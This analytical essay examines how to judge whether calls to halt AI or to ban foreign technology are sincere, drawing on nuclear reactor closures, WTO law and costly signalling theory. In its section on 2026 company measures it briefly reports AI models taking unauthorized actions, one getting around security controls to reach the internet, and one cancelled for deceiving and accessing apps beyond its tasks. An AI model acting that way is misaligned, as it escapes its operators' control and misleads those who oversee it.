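On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, where sabotage would do most harm, and this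 limited scope fits a security aim. They also recommended building up American open models, which would directly help Chinese developers' competitors. An American company that wants to keep a cheap Chinese model could reasonably ask for the limits on federal and infrastructure use without the support for American models.

### China's restriction on Micron

China has faced the same charge. On 21 May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The regulator said a review had found serious security problems, but it did not describe them. Micron had said it stood by the security of its products. The US Commerce Department replied that the restriction had "no basis in fact".

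The decision came seven months after Washington tightened its export controls on advanced chips, and many Americans took it for retaliation. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, or from YMTC and CXMT in China. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, where its business had never recovered.

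American officials complained that China had banned a company without publishing evidence, the same complaint China had made about Huawei. The Chinese regulator published less than Britain did about Huawei or the Commerce Department did about Kaspersky, so outsiders have less reason to believe it, though the chips may still have been unsafe.

### How trade law tests a security claim

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate against each other's goods, but Article XXI of their main treaty contains a security exception. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including in war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that these words leave the decision entirely to the government concerned.

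In April 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel tested Russia's defence in three steps:

1. **Emergency.** The panel decides for itself whether a war or emergency exists. An ordinary political or economic quarrel is not enough.
2. **Good faith.** The government chooses which security interests to protect, but it may not relabel a commercial interest as a security one. The less the situation resembles war, the more it has to explain.
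3. **Plausible link.** The measure must not be implausible as a way to protect those interests.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions had a plausible connection to it. In 2020 Saudi Arabia failed the same test before another panel, over its refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing sports coverage from a Qatari company. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar over security, but the panel saw no plausible way that tolerating the pirate protected the country.

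The third step is easy to pass. The bans on Huawei and Kaspersky would almost certainly pass it, and China could probably offer an explanation for the Micron decision that would pass too. A panel can find a link plausible without finding that the danger is real or that security was the main motive.

Governments can also ignore a ruling. In December 2022 WTO panels decided that American steel and aluminium tariffs, which Trump had justified on security grounds in 2018, did not respond to an emergency in international relations. The tariffs had by then been in place for more than four years. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked the members to hear a case since 2019 because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never became binding. American officials also said they would not let the WTO judge their country's security. No panel has ruled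 on the bans described here.

Countries that halted AI might ban models from a country that refused to stop, and that country could complain to the WTO. Judging by past disputes, the ruling would probably be slow, and the losing side might ignore it.

### The marks of a credible restriction

Courts and trade panels defer so much to governments that others have to judge a restriction by its design and by what the government did afterwards.

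| Restriction | Published technical findings | One rule for all suppliers | Way to remedy the fault | Kept out of trade bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, United States | Few | No | None offered | No |
| Huawei, Britain | Detailed | No | Until 2020 | No known offer |
| Kaspersky | Reasoning about access, no malicious code | No | None accepted | No known offer |
| TikTok | Data collected, little on misuse by China | No, though a general procedure covered other apps | Sale | No |
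| DeepSeek's app, South Korea | A specific breach | Yes, under general privacy law | Yes | No known offer |
| Micron | None | No | None stated | No known offer |

Technical findings persuaded the most sceptical audience when the accused company had helped produce them. Huawei could hardly dismiss a report that its own executive had approved. But findings also have to support the specific measure proposed. Britain proved that Huawei wrote poor code, which was a reason to demand better code, but the argument for a ban depended on China's intentions, which inspecting the software could not reveal. Likewise, someone who calls for a halt to AI because models are close to escaping control would need to publish evidence of that, not just evidence that models make mistakes.

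A rule for all suppliers is harder to write when the fear concerns a foreign government. No change to Kaspersky's code could free the company from Russian law. A government could still set a general criterion, such as barring software with deep access to computers if another state can secretly compel its maker. But American law also lets the authorities secretly demand data from American companies, so other countries could use the same criterion to exclude Microsoft. A government that would not accept its rule being applied to its own companies is protecting itself from a rival, perhaps sincerely, and should not expect the rival to see the rule as a neutral safety standard. A government could more easily accept a halt to AI that also bound its own companies, because the danger of losing control of a model doesn't depend on the developer's nationality.

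The lack of a remedy is weaker evidence of a pretext, because a sincere government may face a danger that nobody knows how to fix. But a government can still say what would change its mind, as South Korea did for DeepSeek and China did not for Micron.

A government damages its credibility most when it trades a restriction away for something unrelated to the danger, which can discredit even a well-founded warning. It could reasonably lift a halt on AI in return for inspections of its rival's data centres, because inspections would reduce the danger. But if it offered to lift the halt in return for lower tariffs, the rival would have good reason to conclude that the halt was never about the danger.

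## Demands that a neighbouring country close its nuclear reactors

The bans on Huawei and TikTok kept foreign products out of governments' own markets. A call for a rival to halt AI is a bigger demand, because the rival would have to switch off a valuable machine on its own territory. The closest precedent is the demand that a neighbouring country close its nuclear reactors. European governments have made such demands since the early 1990s, mostly about Soviet-designed reactors. Some owners closed their reactors and others refused, while Austria and the Czech Republic settled for joint safety reviews.

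Many of the disputed reactors had no *containment*, a massive shell of steel and concrete that holds in radiation after an accident.

| Plant | Hazard claimed | Motive suspected | Leverage | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | Chernobyl-type design, no containment | Little; the quarrel was over cost | EU membership | €1,818m, 1999 to 2020 | Closed 2004 and 2009 |
| Kozloduy 1 to 4, Bulgaria | Old design, no containment | Removing an electricity exporter | EU membership | €1,143m, 1999 to 2020 | Closed 2002 and 2006 |
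| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Same type as Kozloduy | Austrian anti-nuclear politics | EU membership | €849m, 1999 to 2020 | Closed 2006 and 2008 |
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | Same design as the reactor that exploded in 1986 | Ukraine's use of the plant to obtain aid | Western credits | $2,307m, mostly loans | Last reactor closed 2000 |
| Temelín, Czech Republic | Doubts about valves, welds and the reactor vessel | Anti-nuclear politics, hostility to Czech EU entry | Veto on EU entry | None | Running, with joint reviews |
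| Astravets, Belarus | Site near Vilnius, no proper impact assessment | Geopolitics, Lithuania's own reactor plans | Ban on electricity imports | None | Running since 2020 |
| Metsamor, Armenia | Earthquakes, no containment | Pressure from Turkey and Azerbaijan | EU aid | €100m, frozen in 2004 | Still in use, extension to 2036 |

### How Kozloduy 3 and 4 closed

Kozloduy, on the Danube, produced about 40 percent of Bulgaria's electricity from six reactors. The EU wanted the four oldest closed. The official reason, as the Greek MEP Trakatellis (2003), in *Nuclear safety*, summarised it, was that they could not reach internationally acceptable safety standards at a reasonable cost. Bulgaria gave up units 1 and 2 with little resistance but fought for units 3 and 4:

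1. **Upgrades.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, first reviewed the reactors in 1991. Bulgaria then modernised them with some foreign help, at a cost of $311 million by 2002.
2. **Promise.** On 29 November 1999 Bulgaria agreed to close all four units as a condition of joining the EU. Two British MEPs, Chichester and Van Orden (2003), in *Review of the closure dates for the Kozloduy nuclear power plant units*, later objected that the agreement rested on ten-year-old criteria.
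3. **Favourable review.** In June 2002 an IAEA team visited units 3 and 4. It found that their safety now matched the improvements at plants of similar age, and that many measures went further than planned, according to the IAEA (2002).
4. **Conditional offer.** Bulgaria had wanted to keep the units open until 2008 and 2010. On 26 September 2002 the government offered to accept 2006 if EU experts inspected the reactors and the EU took their findings into account, as BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025) recounts.
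5. **The EU's answer.** The EU promised an inspection but confirmed that it would insist on closure whatever the inspectors found, the trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported.
6. **Second favourable review.** The inspectors came in November 2003. Their leader, Antonio Madonna, said that the plant had met all the EU's safety recommendations, according to Bellona (2003), a Norwegian environmental group.
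7. **Closure.** Bulgaria shut both units on 31 December 2006 and joined the EU the next day.

The reviews do not show that the EU's safety argument was false. The IAEA had compared units 3 and 4 with other old plants, whereas the EU's standard was Western reactors. The two units had new control systems and better procedures, but they still lacked a containment. The EU also made Slovakia close two reactors of the same type at Bohunice, and it let Bulgaria keep Kozloduy 5 and 6, which were newer and had containments. Those were Bulgaria's two largest reactors, so sparing them would have been odd if the EU's aim had been to end Bulgaria's electricity exports.

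Bulgarians still had grounds for complaint. Britain, already a member, ran old gas-cooled reactors without containment buildings until 2015, so the EU was stricter with applicants than with its own members. The EU's worst mistake was to promise an inspection and then announce that the result would not matter. If it believed no upgrade could make up for the missing containment, it could have said so and refused the inspection. Anyone who asks a rival to submit an AI model for testing should likewise say beforehand which results would make a halt unnecessary.

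### What the money paid for

The EU's payments compensated for the closures less than their size suggests. The European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) puts them at €3.8 billion for eight reactors between 1999 and 2020. Until 2013, some of this money helped to replace the lost electricity. The rest was spent on dismantling the plants and handling their waste, which the owners would eventually have had to pay for even if the reactors had run to the end of their lives.

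BTA cites an estimate that closing the four Bulgarian reactors early cost more than €8 billion. According to the auditors' figures, the four together had produced about 9.4 terawatt-hours a year. Critics of the closure, citing the IAEA, said units 3 and 4 could have run safely for another eight or nine years. If all four had run for nine more years, they would have produced about 84 terawatt-hours, worth €4.2 billion at an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour, before subtracting the cost of fuel and wages. The €8 billion estimate therefore looks high, but the EU's €1,143 million replaced only part of the lost income.

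Lithuania was worse off. By 2015 it was €1.6 billion short of the cost of dismantling Ignalina, and the work was due to last until 2038. The plant's first reactor had stopped in 2004, but until 2014 Lithuanian law prohibited closing it irreversibly unless the money for dismantling it was assured.

Ukraine bargained harder over Chernobyl, where two reactors were still working in 1995. They supplied only 5 percent of the country's electricity, but European credits for oil and gas imports depended on closing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Is Due to Be Closed by the Year 2000*. Prime Minister Yevhen Marchuk threatened to modernise the reactors unless the West provided $4 billion. Ukraine settled for less on 20 December 1995. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries* with the G-7 listed $498 million in grants and $1,809 million in loans,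 which were partly for finishing two newer reactors elsewhere in Ukraine.

Down To Earth's *Chernobyl impasse solved* cites a source close to the talks who said the agreement's wording was deliberately ambiguous so that both sides could claim victory. This made it possible to sign, but the two sides then argued about money for years. President Leonid Kuchma warned that Ukraine would act alone or turn to Russia if it got no help with the replacement reactors. Ukraine closed Chernobyl's last reactor in December 2000 and finished the two replacements in 2004, mostly without the Western loans.

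### Temelín and the Melk process

Temelín is a Czech nuclear plant of Soviet design with American control technology, about 50 kilometres from Austria. Austrians had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum that kept their own finished plant at Zwentendorf from opening, so their dislike of reactors was real and older than the dispute over Temelín. But RFE/RL (2002) points out that Austria began lobbying against Temelín only after communism collapsed, and that its government also used the campaign to regain support at home.

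On 12 December 2000 Czech prime minister Miloš Zeman and Austrian chancellor Wolfgang Schüssel met in the Austrian town of Melk, with an EU commissioner present. Zeman promised Austria information, a say in some safety reviews and an assessment of the plant's environmental impact. Schüssel promised to prevent protesters from blockading the border again. The Czechs also agreed not to start commercial operation until the agreed studies were complete. This resembles a pause with an end condition, although Austria did not get the reactor's test runs stopped.

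The safety review began in February 2001, when Austrian experts listed 29 concerns. Czech experts answered with documents, workshops and a visit to the plant. In May the two sides and experts from the European Commission met in Brussels to agree on an outcome for each concern. The European Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) records that they closed nine, passed ten to regular Austrian-Czech meetings and left ten for further review. The Commission's experts were there to help the two sides understand each other and did not rule on whether the plant was safe.

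One dispute concerned valves that release steam from the reactor's cooling system. Austria feared that a valve might stick open if a mixture of steam and water rushed through it, which could lead to a severe accident. The Czechs replied that similar valves had passed tests for another plant. Some of the test data were commercial secrets, and the Austrians were not satisfied. The experts left the question to a later EU review, so it did not stop progress on the other issues.

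In November 2001 Austria agreed to let the Czech Republic complete the energy part of its EU entry talks in return for seven safety commitments. The far-right Freedom Party, a partner in Austria's government, rejected the deal and organised a petition to veto Czech membership unless Temelín closed. Radio Prague's *Anti-Temelin petition signed by close to a million Austrians* gives the final count as 915,220, nearly a sixth of Austrian voters. Zeman said the petition was "not aimed at Temelin, but rather against Czech membership in the EU". Austria's economics minister, from the other governing party, agreed. The charge was plausible against the organisers, who were still demanding closure after Austria had won its safety commitments, but less so against the signatories, many of whom probably just feared another Chernobyl.

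The Austrian side also remained suspicious after the agreement. In a later resolution, *Entschließung*, the Austrian Parliament urged the government to take legal action against the Czech Republic for breaking its commitments. A joint parliamentary commission met four times in 2007 and 2008. It settled some technical questions, such as how to calculate the effects of a severe accident, but could not agree on the legal status of the two deals, according to the Government of the Czech Republic's *Parliamentary Commission “Temelín“ Declares Its Mission Completed* (2008). Austria still opposed nuclear energy on principle. The two countries' nuclear officials still meet every year, and Temelín is still running.

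### Astravets and Metsamor

Lithuania had less success against Astravets, a plant that Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, built in Belarus about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. Lithuania objected that Belarus had chosen the site before assessing the danger to its neighbours. In February 2019, the countries belonging to the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental harm across borders, found that Belarus had broken three of its articles by failing to justify the site and to consult properly, as The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* reported. The finding was about procedure and did not establish that the reactors were unsafe.

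Lithuania also gave Belarus reasons to suspect its motives. It had planned a new reactor at Visaginas, and Belarus had accused it of violating the same convention there, according to Bellona. When Lithuania's parliament asked neighbouring countries to refuse electricity from Astravets, it also warned that energy insecurity kept the Baltic states in Russia's sphere of influence, as L24's *The Seimas calls on the neighbouring states to deny access to electricity* reports. A country can sincerely fear both an accident and Russian influence, but a rival will treat the second fear as the real motive.

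Lithuania relied mainly on a law barring electricity from unsafe foreign plants. It stopped buying electricity from Belarus in November 2020, when the first Belarusian reactor began supplying power. Some Belarusian electricity still reached Lithuania because the Baltic states shared a grid with Belarus and could not agree on a joint boycott (LRT, 2021). Belarus has since started a second reactor and may build a third. Lithuania was still protesting to other EU governments in March 2026.

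Armenia's Metsamor plant stands in an earthquake zone about 15 kilometres from Turkey. The Soviet authorities shut it after the 1988 earthquake, and Armenia restarted one of its two reactors in 1995, during an energy crisis. In 1998, Armenia agreed with the EU to close the plant within six years. It missed the deadline, and in 2004 the EU froze €100 million in aid (Krikorian 2024, *Armenia Looks West to Reduce Nuclear Energy Dependency on Russia*). Armenia's trade minister said that a safe closure and replacement power would cost up to $1 billion (Bellona 2004).

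Turkey and Azerbaijan have also called for Armenia's reactor to close. Both have long kept their borders with Armenia shut, so Armenians have reason to see these demands as part of a wider campaign. But the EU, which has no such quarrel with Armenia, made the same demand, which suggests that the danger was real whatever Turkey's and Azerbaijan's motives. Armenia has since hired Rosatom for a $65 million upgrade meant to keep the reactor running until 2036, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Armenia*.

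### Why some demands succeeded

EU membership explains the results better than expert findings or money do. Lithuania closed Ignalina, which supplied about 82 percent of its electricity according to DW's *Austria's Nuclear Fear* (2002). Armenia refused to close Metsamor, which supplied 36 percent of its electricity in 2003. The EU could offer Lithuania membership but offered Armenia only aid worth a small part of its stated costs. Belarus did not want to join the EU, and losing electricity sales to Lithuania did not make it give up a new plant. But Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia all closed reactors as part of the same EU enlargement, so the three closures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

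Expert judgment mattered most at the beginning, when the EU was deciding which reactor designs were worth upgrading. Temelín's was one of them, which helps explain why Austria could not get the plant closed even though it could veto Czech membership of the EU. Once a reactor was on the closure list, as Kozloduy was, favourable reviews did not save it.

Money made closure easier to accept, as funds for poorer countries do in some environmental treaties, but it did not end the argument anywhere. In January 2009 a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off gas to much of Europe. Slovakia's government decided to restart the Bohunice reactor it had shut less than two weeks earlier, and Bulgaria's president called for restarting a unit at Kozloduy. Both reactors stayed shut because the gas returned and a restart would have broken the countries' EU treaties. Both countries had closed their reactors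 because they valued EU membership more than keeping them open, not because they had come to believe the reactors were too dangerous to run.

A rival could therefore agree to halt AI without believing the safety argument, but it would look for a chance to restart. Neither the United States nor China can offer the other anything comparable to EU membership. Washington could offer to lift its chip controls, but that would give Beijing another reason to think the halt was about trade.

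### How an AI halt differs

Closing a reactor is easier to verify and harder to reverse than halting AI development. A reactor can't be moved, inspectors can walk through it, and neighbours can see whether it is running. Once the owner starts dismantling it, a restart soon becomes impractical. An AI developer can copy a model's weights to another building and resume training as soon as the chips are switched on. Austrian and Czech experts could not agree about a valve even with access to the plant, so American and Chinese experts would probably find it even harder to agree about a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

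The danger from a reactor is also more local than the danger from AI. Closing Ignalina removed the risk of an accident there, whatever other countries did with their own plants, but a country that halts AI alone is still exposed to AI developed elsewhere.

Bulgaria lost electricity, jobs and export income when it closed reactors at Kozloduy. These losses could be measured in money, so the EU could offer to cover part of them. Unlike Bulgaria, a country that halts AI could also lose its lead to a rival, and no payment would restore it.

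Austria had no working reactors, so it could demand the closure of Temelín without switching off anything of its own. A leading AI power's call for a joint halt would be easier to believe, because that country would have to stop its own most valuable work too.

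## Costly actions that show a call to halt is sincere

Austria gave up nothing by making its demand, so the Czechs could learn little from it about how much Austria feared Temelín. The sincerity of people who call for a halt to AI is similarly hard to judge if they only make a statement. They would be more convincing if they made a sacrifice that someone with a hidden competitive aim would be unwilling to make. Economists and political scientists call such an action a *costly signal*.

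### How far a statement or an action should persuade

Suppose a listener starts with a probability *p* that the caller is sincere. If a share *a* of sincere callers would do what this caller has done, and a share *b* of pretenders would do it too, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

A suspicious rival might start out believing there is a 20 percent chance that a call to halt is sincere. Perhaps 90 percent of sincere callers would issue a public warning, but so would 80 percent of pretenders. A warning would therefore raise the rival's belief only to 22 percent (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64)). If the caller instead does something that 60 percent of sincere callers but only 5 percent of pretenders would do, the rival's belief rises to 75 percent (0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04)).

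| What the rival observes | Sincere callers | Pretenders | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public warning | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| A costly action | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| No costly action, though the caller had the chance | 40% | 95% | 10% |

An action is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a sincere caller is more likely to take it than a pretender. Repeating a warning adds little evidence, because anyone willing to give it once will give it again. When Anthropic called for a way to pause AI in June 2026, analysts at Fudan University read the paper as part of a safety narrative that strengthened the company's market position. The paper could not prove the analysts wrong, because a pretender could have published it too.

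### What the action has to cost

An action separates sincere callers from pretenders if it costs more than a pretender would gain from being believed but less than a sincere caller would pay to avert the danger. For example, a pretender might expect an extra $3 billion in profit if its rivals stopped, while a sincere company would pay up to $20 billion to make them stop. Only the sincere company would then take an action that costs $10 billion. Both would take one that costs $1 billion, and neither would take one that costs $30 billion, so those actions wouldn't show which company is sincere.

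If the action has a one-in-four chance of persuading the rivals, both limits fall to a quarter, so an action costing between $0.75 billion and $5 billion would show sincerity. But if a halt would be worth $50 billion to a pretender, no price works, because the pretender would be willing to spend more than the sincere company. This could happen in an industry where companies are worth more than a trillion dollars. The caller then has to reduce what a pretender could gain, for instance by accepting terms that shrink its own lead.

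In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can show that it is sincere. It *sinks costs* when it spends something it can't recover, such as by mobilising troops. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, such as by making a promise that voters will punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing if they keep the promise.

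Anthropic weakened such a promise in February 2026, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its safety policy had committed it to stop work on new models if they outpaced its safeguards. The reason it gave, as quoted by PC Gamer, was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead. That may be true, but it was also true when Anthropic made the promise. The promise did little to bind the company, which had written the policy itself and could rewrite it. A contract that made it pay its competitors if it resumed training would have been harder to escape.

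Fearon was mainly interested in threats, but Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies the same reasoning to reassurance between states that would cooperate if they trusted each other. Kydd argues that a reassuring gesture has to be big enough that an aggressive state would refuse to make it, yet small enough that a peaceful state could survive if the other side took advantage. Game theorists call a situation where cooperation depends on trust in this way a stag hunt, because each hunter prefers to help catch the stag, but only if the others won't run off after a hare. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation becomes likelier "the more credibly we signal willingness to play our part".

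Charles Osgood had proposed something similar in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government following his plan would:

1. announce a small conciliatory step in advance, with a date;
2. take the step on time, whether or not the rival has promised anything;
3. choose steps that the rival can check and that leave the country able to defend itself;
4. invite the rival to respond in its own way, and take a larger step if it does.

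Osgood wanted the government to keep taking small steps for a while even if the rival did nothing. Jervis hypothesized that people explain away evidence more easily when it arrives in pieces, which is a reason to doubt that small steps would be enough.

### The Soviet test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev tried something very like Osgood's plan. On 6 August 1985, forty years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had announced the moratorium a week earlier. It was due to end on 1 January, but he offered to continue it if the United States stopped testing too.

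The Reagan administration dismissed the Soviet offer to pause nuclear testing as propaganda. Officials said that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause, while the United States still had new warheads to test. They also remembered 1961, when the Soviet Union broke a three-year pause with a large series of explosions that it must have prepared in advance. These were fair objections to the original offer, since an insincere government would also willingly stop for five months after a busy year of testing if doing so might stop the other side.

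The extensions are harder to explain this way. Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium, and the Soviet Union went almost 19 months without a test while the United States conducted more than twenty. A government that was only pretending should have resumed testing once it was clear that the United States would not join. The Soviets resumed on 26 February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year.

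In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor the main Soviet nuclear testing ground. By July American seismologists were running instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the site. Soviet governments had refused foreign monitoring for decades because they regarded it as spying. A state that planned to test in secret would have kept refusing, so letting the Americans in was better evidence of sincerity than announcing a halt. But when the Soviets resumed testing, they made the Americans switch off the instruments during the explosions.

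The monitoring had some effect in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest American tests, though it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The administration still opposed a test ban, mainly because it held that a country relying on nuclear weapons has to test them. Proof that Gorbachev sincerely wanted a ban would not have answered that objection. A costly action can answer the charge that a call to halt is a pretext, but it can't persuade people who would reject a halt no matter who proposed it.

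### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and remove the units trained to cross rivers under fire.

Gorbachev withdrew tanks and bridging equipment from near the border with West Germany. NATO feared this equipment because an army would need it for a surprise attack, and Western governments could watch it leave. Dulles had explained away a larger Soviet cut in 1956, and his successors could have said that Gorbachev was just saving money, since Soviet finances were bad. But a government that only wanted to save money could have sent home soldiers from anywhere.

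Even so, Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. President George H. W. Bush spent months reviewing policy before he spoke in May of moving beyond containment. Later that year Gorbachev let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, a much greater sacrifice for Moscow than the troop cuts. Kydd credits a series of such steps with convincing the West. The troop cuts impressed the West sooner than the moratorium had because they removed forces the West feared.

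### The AI companies' measures of 2026

When someone calls for a halt to AI, rivals mainly fear that the caller will keep improving its own systems, so the most convincing measures are those that slow the caller's own research. By this standard, most of what AI companies did in 2026 was weak evidence of sincerity.

Some measures followed a company's own failures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. A company that only pretended to want a halt would have done the same, because a model that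 ignores its owner's controls endangers the owner. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI cancelled **GPT-6.1 Astra** shortly before its planned release in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety tests, one of staying within authorised tasks and one of reporting what it had done. Customers don't want an agent that hides its actions, so a company that cared only about sales might have cancelled it too. The loss was also limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But a company that cancelled a model for show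 would probably have announced it, whereas OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

**Paused releases.** Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. It loses revenue by doing this, but an American company that keeps its best model to itself is unlikely to reassure a Chinese developer, because it could still use that model to build the next one. Anthropic also delayed the model's full use inside the company, which is stronger evidence of sincerity because it slows Anthropic's own work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling both "costly delays". Johnson also describes the six-week delay as a delay in releasing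 a model, when Amodei had put off pretraining one, so rivals who depend on the press may not know what a company has given up.

**The training delay.** Amodei said that no incident lay behind the decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks, so Anthropic was not merely repairing a fault. But it could easily afford to wait. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion from investors eleven days earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The delay may not explain the rise, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend, but investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

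Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the course of AI development, estimate that the delay would add a median of 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland suspects that the model's estimate is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Losing 2 to 3 days over six weeks is equivalent to working at about 94 percent of normal speed.

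That estimate measures the benefit to safety, while the strength of a signal depends on how much the sender gives up. A company might lose billions in sales by delaying a model and still postpone the danger by only a few days. But a rival state worries more about Anthropic's capabilities than its sales, and by Lifland's estimate the delay hardly slowed those capabilities. A company that was only pretending to want a halt could therefore have accepted the same delay.

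Nolan reports a less noticed measure that is harder to fake without sacrifice. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company whose real aim was to extend its lead would want them building models. However, some of the security work also protects Anthropic's own secrets, so a company that was only pretending to be sincere might have moved some of these staff anyway.

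Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed for legislation, Lifland estimates delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The 14-day wait applies to the research that rivals fear most, and it delays Anthropic again with every model. But Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it at any time. Outsiders also can't see whether staff are keeping to it, so an insincere company could announce the same rule and ignore it.

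**Outside evaluators.** The value of the 14-day wait therefore depends on the outsiders to whom Anthropic has given access. In October the company began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic had made its promise alone, but several companies then pledged in an accord with the White House to work with outside evaluators, so the same step now does less to set a company apart.

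A company whose call to halt was insincere would worry about what evaluators might find, unless it could control what they published. Anthropic has some control over what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. A sincere company would also want to keep such secrets, especially if it feared a race. But readers in Beijing can't check the evidence they would most want to see, so they have to take METR's word for it.

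Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives the company less credit, saying that it sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and at other times had no real choice.

Suppose the training delay, the 14-day wait and the evaluators are each one and a half times as likely from a sincere company as from a pretender. If they were independent, together they would raise a rival's belief that the company is sincere from 20 to 46 percent. The true figure is lower, because a company that had decided to look sincere would probably have adopted all three. Lifland thinks a much larger step is needed. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China",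 and to resume slowly if China refuses a deal. Carlsmith describes an even bigger sacrifice, dropping out of the race and falling behind. Hardly any pretender would do that, but a company that did would have little influence over those still racing.

### How rivals could check that a developer has stopped

Training an AI model produces no signal comparable to the tremor from a Soviet nuclear test, which seismometers in Norway could pick up whether or not Moscow agreed. Rivals can detect a large data centre by its size, heat and electricity use, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell which, they would need people inside the company or instruments on its chips.

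Amodei's September essay calls resident evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and wants them to examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for them. Accenture has a commercial interest in pleasing clients like Anthropic. METR is more independent, but it is American, and China would want its own inspectors. The US government has accused Chinese companies of copying American models, so it would probably regard those inspectors as spies.

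Instruments could reveal less about a company's secrets. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit worked out a way to check training by examining chips. A version for a halt would go roughly as follows:

1. Governments trace advanced chips from the few factories that make them and register every large cluster.
2. The chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on, in a form that reveals nothing by itself.
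3. The developer hands over records of the work that supposedly produced those snapshots.
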